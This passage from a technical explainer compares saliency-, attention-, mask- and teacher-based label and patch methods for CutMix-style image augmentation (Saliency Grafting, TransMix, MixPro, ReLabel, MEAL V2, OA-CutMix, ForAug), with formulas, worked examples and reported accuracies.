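SaliencyMix loses more with the first network and less with the second. Variety could plausibly explain why random patches do so well, but these results don't show whether it does.

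## Training methods that allow for errors in the map

Some training methods work around a faulty saliency map instead of computing a better one. They choose the patch from among several regions, adjust the label to fit the finished image, or replace the map with a mask of the labelled object.

### Sampling from the salient regions

Park, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Grafting*, object that methods such as SaliencyMix keep showing the network the same part of each object. Their own method chooses new regions every time:

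1. Compute a coarse saliency map of both images by adding up the magnitudes of all the feature maps in the last convolutional layer.
2. Convert the source's map into shares that add up to 1.
3. Keep the regions whose share is above average.
4. Draw a probability p for the whole batch, and select each remaining region with that probability.
5. Paste the selected regions onto the target at the same coordinates.
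6. Set the label by how much of each image's saliency is still visible.

The share of region k, whose saliency is s(k), is

share(k) = exp(s(k)/T) / Σ_m exp(s(m)/T)

where T controls how strongly the shares favour the highest values. Suppose a cat picture has four regions, with saliency values of 0.9 for the face, 0.8 for the back, 0.3 for the tail and 0.1 for the wall. At T = 0.2, the shares are 60%, 36%, 3% and 1%, so the face and the back are above the average of 25%. If p is 0.5, a quarter of the mixed pictures show the back without the face, which SaliencyMix would rarely produce.

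If the map peaks on a lamp instead of the labelled cat, sampling from several candidates means the lamp appears in only some of the pictures. This limits the harm from a single bad peak, but it doesn't help when the map misses the cat altogether.

Park and colleagues tested the two halves of the method separately on CIFAR-100. The table shows the error.

| Regions | Label | WideResNet-28-10 | PyramidNet-200 |
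| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the highest | Area | 16.34% | 14.63% |
| Sampled | Area | 15.67% | 14.14% |
| Sampled | Visible saliency | 15.32% | 13.94% |

About two thirds of the improvement comes from sampling and the rest from the label. Lowering the threshold until every region could be selected raised the error to about that of CutMix, so the map does contribute something. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the error was 22.35%, compared with 22.49% for Puzzle Mix and 22.92% for CutMix.

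The map in step 1 doesn't depend on the label, so it can't distinguish an ox from a barn. Replacing it with CAM, which does depend on the class, raised the error on WideResNet-28-10 from 15.32% to 15.70%. Park and colleagues suggest that class-specific maps leave out the object when the network predicts the wrong class. Pictures in CIFAR-100 also tend to show a single object, so a map that distinguishes between objects has little advantage in this test.

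### Labelling by visible saliency

Write s_S and s_T for the saliency maps of the source and the target, and M for the mask of pasted regions. The label rule in Saliency Grafting first computes how much of each map survives:

I_S = ‖s_S ⊙ M‖ / ‖s_S‖

I_T = ‖s_T ⊙ (1 − M)‖ / ‖s_T‖

source label weight = I_S / (I_S + I_T)

A random CutMix patch could easily cover 20% of the picture but hold only 5% of the source map's total saliency, for example if it shows a piece of wall and the tip of a cat's tail. Saliency Grafting wouldn't select this patch, because it only pastes regions with above-average saliency. If the patch also covers 10% of the saliency in the dog picture beneath it, the other 90% stays visible.

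By area, the label is 20% cat. If the bars in the formula stand for a plain sum, the new rule gives

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) = 5.3%

Park and colleagues actually use the square root of the sum of squares, though they say other norms give similar results. If the saliency is spread evenly inside the patch and evenly outside it, I_S is 0.105 and I_T is 0.976, so the cat gets 9.7%. The choice of norm matters more for a flat map. With two flat maps and r = 0.2, the source gets 20% with plain sums, the same as under the area rule, but 33% with the square root of the sum of squares.

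The weights always add up to 1, even when the picture shows little of either animal. If the same patch covered 90% of the dog's saliency, the plain-sum rule would give the cat 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 33% and the dog 67%.

A wrong map can also make the label less accurate than the area rule would. Suppose the source is the ox photograph and the patch shows the barn but no ox, yet holds 60% of the map's saliency. If 90% of the target's saliency is still visible, "ox" gets 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 40% of the label, twice the 20% it would get by area.

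### Labels from attention

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *TransMix*, leave the CutMix picture unchanged and set the label with the attention map of the vision transformer in training. The network processes the mixed picture, and the program adds up the attention from the class token to the pasted patch:

w = Σ_k A(k) · M(k)

Here A(k) is the attention to image patch k, and M(k) is 1 if that patch came from the source and 0 otherwise. In the ImageNet experiments, the source label's weight is the mean of w and the area r. If the patch with r = 0.2 receives 5% of the attention, the cat label gets a weight of 12.5%. Averaging with the area limits the harm from a bad attention map, but a patch that contains none of the object still gets at least half the weight that its area alone would give it.

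TransMix needs no extra pass through the network. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of 12 transformers by 0.3 to 0.9 points. With DeiT-S, it reached 80.7%, compared with 79.8% for both CutMix and Puzzle Mix and 79.2% for SaliencyMix.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't support the idea that a more accurate map gives better labels. They replaced the network's own attention with that of a fixed network trained by DINO, a method of learning without labels whose attention maps they describe as better. Accuracy was 80.6%, practically the same as with the network's own attention. With a fixed network trained on ImageNet labels, it was 80.4%. They suggest that a map that changes during training gives more varied labels, which would be a benefit unrelated to finding the object.

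The attention map also has faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp edges of a pasted rectangle can attract attention even if the rectangle shows only wall. Attention doesn't depend on the class, so attention to the barn in an ox photograph counts as evidence for "ox". Early in training, the network has learned too little for its attention to be informative.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MixPro*, address the problem of early training by relying on attention only as far as the network's prediction agrees with the area label:

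source label weight = α · w + (1 − α) · r

where α is the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the area label. It is close to 1 when the two agree and close to 0 when they have little in common. With DeiT-S, MixPro reached 81.3%, 0.6 points more than TransMix. Not all of that comes from the label, because MixPro also replaces the single rectangle with a scattered grid of squares.

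The cosine similarity is an imperfect guide, because it also falls when the network is right and the area label is wrong. Suppose 60% of a mixed picture is wall from a cat photograph and the rest shows a dog. The network correctly predicts 99% dog and 1% cat, while the area label is 40% dog and 60% cat, so α is only 0.56. If the wall attracts 5% of the attention, the cat's weight is

0.56 · 0.05 + 0.44 · 0.60 = 29%

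That is better than 60%, but the method gives attention less influence just when the area label most needs correcting.

### A label for every crop

Random crops cause label mismatch even without mixing. Yun and colleagues propose ReLabel, which gives each crop its own label. They use EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier trained first on a much larger collection of photographs and then on ImageNet. They remove the step that averages its features over the picture, so it outputs a score for every class at each position of a 15 × 15 grid. The scores for any one class are essentially that class's CAM.

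The program computes the grids once and stores them. During training, it averages the scores over the grid positions R that the crop covers and applies a softmax:

y(crop) = softmax( (1/|R|) · Σ_{(i,j)∈R} L(i, j) )

L(i, j) is the list of class scores at one position. Suppose a crop around the barn in the ox photograph has average scores of 4 for "barn", 2 for "fence" and 1 for "ox". If we ignore the other classes, the crop's label is 84% barn, 11% fence and 4% ox. The original label would have been 100% ox.

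These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "Whole picture" means that every crop of a photograph gets the same label.

| Label | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 77.5% |
| One class, whole picture | 77.5% |
| One class, each crop | 78.4% |
| Several classes, whole picture | 78.5% |
| Several classes, each crop | 78.9% |

Replacing the original label with the strong classifier's top class does not improve accuracy by itself. The gain comes from allowing several classes in a label and matching the label to the crop. Adding CutMix raised accuracy further, to 80.2%.

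Computing ReLabel's score maps took about 10 GPU-hours, or 3% of the time needed to train the ResNet-50. Storing only the top five classes reduced the data from about 1 TB to 10 GB.

The quality of the labels depends on the classifier that produces them. With a weaker classifier, EfficientNet-B1, accuracy fell to 76.1%, lower than with the original labels. Yun and colleagues also measured directly how much map errors reduce performance on COCO, where people have outlined the objects. The table shows mean average precision, a score for predicting all the classes in a picture.

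| Source of the crop labels | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-picture labels | 69.0% | 76.6% |
| Score maps from a classifier | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Human outlines | 73.2% | 80.9% |

The score maps achieve 88% of the possible gain with the smaller network but only 56% with the larger one.

### Labels from a teacher

A program can avoid maps altogether by showing each crop to a trained network, the teacher, and using its predicted probabilities as the label. This is a form of knowledge distillation. Shen and Savvides (2020), in *MEAL V2*, average the predictions of K teachers and train the new network, the student, to match them:

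y(x) = (1/K) · Σ_t p_t(x)

loss = −Σ_c y_c(x) · ln p_c(x)

Here p_t(x) is teacher t's list of probabilities for crop x, and p_c(x) is the student's probability for class c. The original label is not used. If a crop shows only the barn, the teachers can label it "barn", and if it shows both the animal and the barn, they can split the probability between the two.

A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 80.67% on ImageNet, compared with 76.15% for the standard version. Better labels for badly placed crops probably explain only part of this gain. The student also started from well-trained weights and then trained further. The results for individual classes that Shen and Savvides report suggest that it benefited, too, from the information in the teacher's probabilities about how alike two breeds look, which is useful even when every crop contains the whole dog. Accuracy rose from 80% to 92% for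 standard poodles and from 58% to 66% for toy poodles, but didn't change for jays.

Running a teacher on every crop takes a lot of compute. Yun and colleagues compared ReLabel with distillation from a large teacher, EfficientNet-B7. Distillation reached 79.0% accuracy, practically the same as ReLabel, but took 78 GPU-days instead of about 14.

Both methods also pass on the biases of the network that supplies the labels. If that network recognises oxen partly by the meadow, its label for a crop of empty meadow gives some weight to "ox". Unlike a saliency map, the label doesn't show which part of the crop led to that weight.

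### Asking for the object by name

Unlike a visual saliency detector, which marks whatever stands out, a prompted segmenter marks the thing named in its prompt. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on 5.2 million images with 4 million different phrases. Given the phrase "ox" and a photograph of oxen near a barn, the model is meant to outline every ox but not the barn.

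SAM 3 also estimates whether the named thing is in the picture at all. The score of each candidate region is

score = P(phrase applies to something in the picture) · P(region matches the phrase, if so)

A saliency map has no equivalent of the first factor.

Names can be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues give the example of "mouse", which can mean the animal or the computer device. To reduce such errors in OA-CutMix, Nauen and colleagues add a broader category to each prompt, such as "bird" after the name of a species. They compute the masks once, then make ordinary CutMix pictures and change only the label:

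source label weight = f_S / (f_S + f_T)

In the absolute version, f_S and f_T are the numbers of visible object pixels from the source and the target. In the relative version, they are the fractions of each object that are visible. Suppose all 20,000 pixels of a dog are visible, and the patch shows 2,500 of a cat's 5,000 pixels. The cat's share of the label is 2,500 / 22,500 = 11% in the absolute version and 0.5 / 1.5 = 33% in the relative version. In both versions, the cat's share is zero if the patch misses its mask.

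Nauen and colleagues trained two vision transformers on three datasets, and the relative version was the most accurate method in all six combinations. Its average accuracy was 75.92%, compared with 74.02% for CutMix and 72.89% for Puzzle Mix. With ResNets it also had the highest average, but it beat Puzzle Mix by only 0.05 points and came first in only one of the six cases. The relative version took about 1 millisecond to mix a batch, compared with 301 milliseconds for Puzzle Mix.

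They take this as support for the view that saliency-guided mixing helps mainly by making the labels more accurate. One of their own experiments complicates that explanation. They computed the label weights from deliberately wrong masks and trained two networks on Tiny-ImageNet with the relative version:

| Mask behind the label | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (CutMix) | 58.86% | 61.79% |
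| From a picture of another class | 62.50% | 63.39% |
| From another picture of the same class | 62.05% | 63.39% |
| Box around the right object | 64.04% | 63.96% |
| SAM 3 mask of the right object | 64.94% | 64.48% |

Masks from unrelated pictures produce about 60% of the gain. The share is lower with the absolute version, at 48% for DeiT-S and 19% for the ResNet-50. A mask from another picture still gives less weight to patches from the corners, because objects tend to be near the middle. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the typical position of objects, and the rest from the object's position in the particular picture.

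Boxes give only an object's rough position but achieve most of what exact outlines do, which is encouraging for anyone without a good segmenter. SAM 3's masks did slightly better than human outlines on a set of bird photographs, and Nauen and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the human outlines.

### Giving the object a new background

With a mask, a program can also move the object to a new background. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) cuts out the labelled object with an earlier prompted segmenter, fills the hole with generated background, and pastes the object onto a background from another picture at a random position and a varied size. This weakens the link between oxen and meadows while keeping the label "ox".

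Filling the hole was essential. A small vision transformer reached only 43.0% on ImageNet when it was trained on objects pasted onto ordinary photographs, which still contained their own objects. Removing those objects and filling the holes first raised accuracy to 68.7%. Mixing unaltered photographs back into the training raised it to 81.2%, and the full method reached 81.4%, compared with 79.1% without ForAug. The gain depends on the rest of the training, since ForAug hardly changed accuracy for the small and medium networks under a stronger recipe that included both mixup and CutMix.

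On average, 91.0% of a mask's area lay inside the annotated boxes for the labelled object. Masks that were too large did little harm, but accuracy fell quickly when masks were too small and cut off parts of the object. When the outline is uncertain, the mask should therefore include some extra background.

ForAug can still choose the wrong mask, because it relies on classifiers to pick among up to three candidates. It prefers a cut-out that the classifiers recognise and a background that they don't:

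score = ln P(class | cut-out) + ln(1 − P(class | background)) + 2 · ln(1 − |a − 0.1|)

where a is the object's size relative to the background. Suppose the classifiers recognise dog sleds mainly by the dogs. A mask of the sled alone might give probabilities of 0.3 for the cut-out and 0.6 for the background, while a mask of sled and dogs together gives 0.9 and 0.1. With a at 0.05 and 0.3, the scores are −2.2 and −0.7, so the program would keep the dogs.

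Other methods get their masks from sources other than saliency maps. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a small detector on a few annotated images. It uses separate thresholds for cutting out the object and for clearing the background, because a generator may redraw the object if a piece of it is left behind. *Bg-Mix* (2026) recombines objects and backgrounds in electron microscope images that already have masks. One of its options enlarges the largest object-free square to fill the frame, which avoids having to fill the hole left by a removed object.

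### When the label itself is false

Volkov and colleagues found that roughly 12% of ImageNet validation images have false labels, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Even a perfect segmenter would not help with these images.

SAM 3's estimate of whether the object is present could help to detect such cases, but OA-CutMix mostly overrides it. If no region scores at least 0.5, the program lowers the threshold as far as 0.01 to get a mask. Only 1.6% of ImageNet images have no mask, and another 17.5% get one only because of the lower threshold. Some of those masks must cover real objects that are hard to recognise. But if the training labels are about as unreliable as the validation labels, most false labels still get a mask, perhaps around the bridge.

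ReLabel and teacher labels can correct a false label because they compute the new label without using the original. When Yun and colleagues weighted the original label and ReLabel's equally, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.3%. However, the classifier that supplies the new labels learned its classes from ImageNet's original labels. It can correct occasional mistakes, but if most sidewinders in the training set are labelled "Saharan horned viper", it will probably repeat the error.
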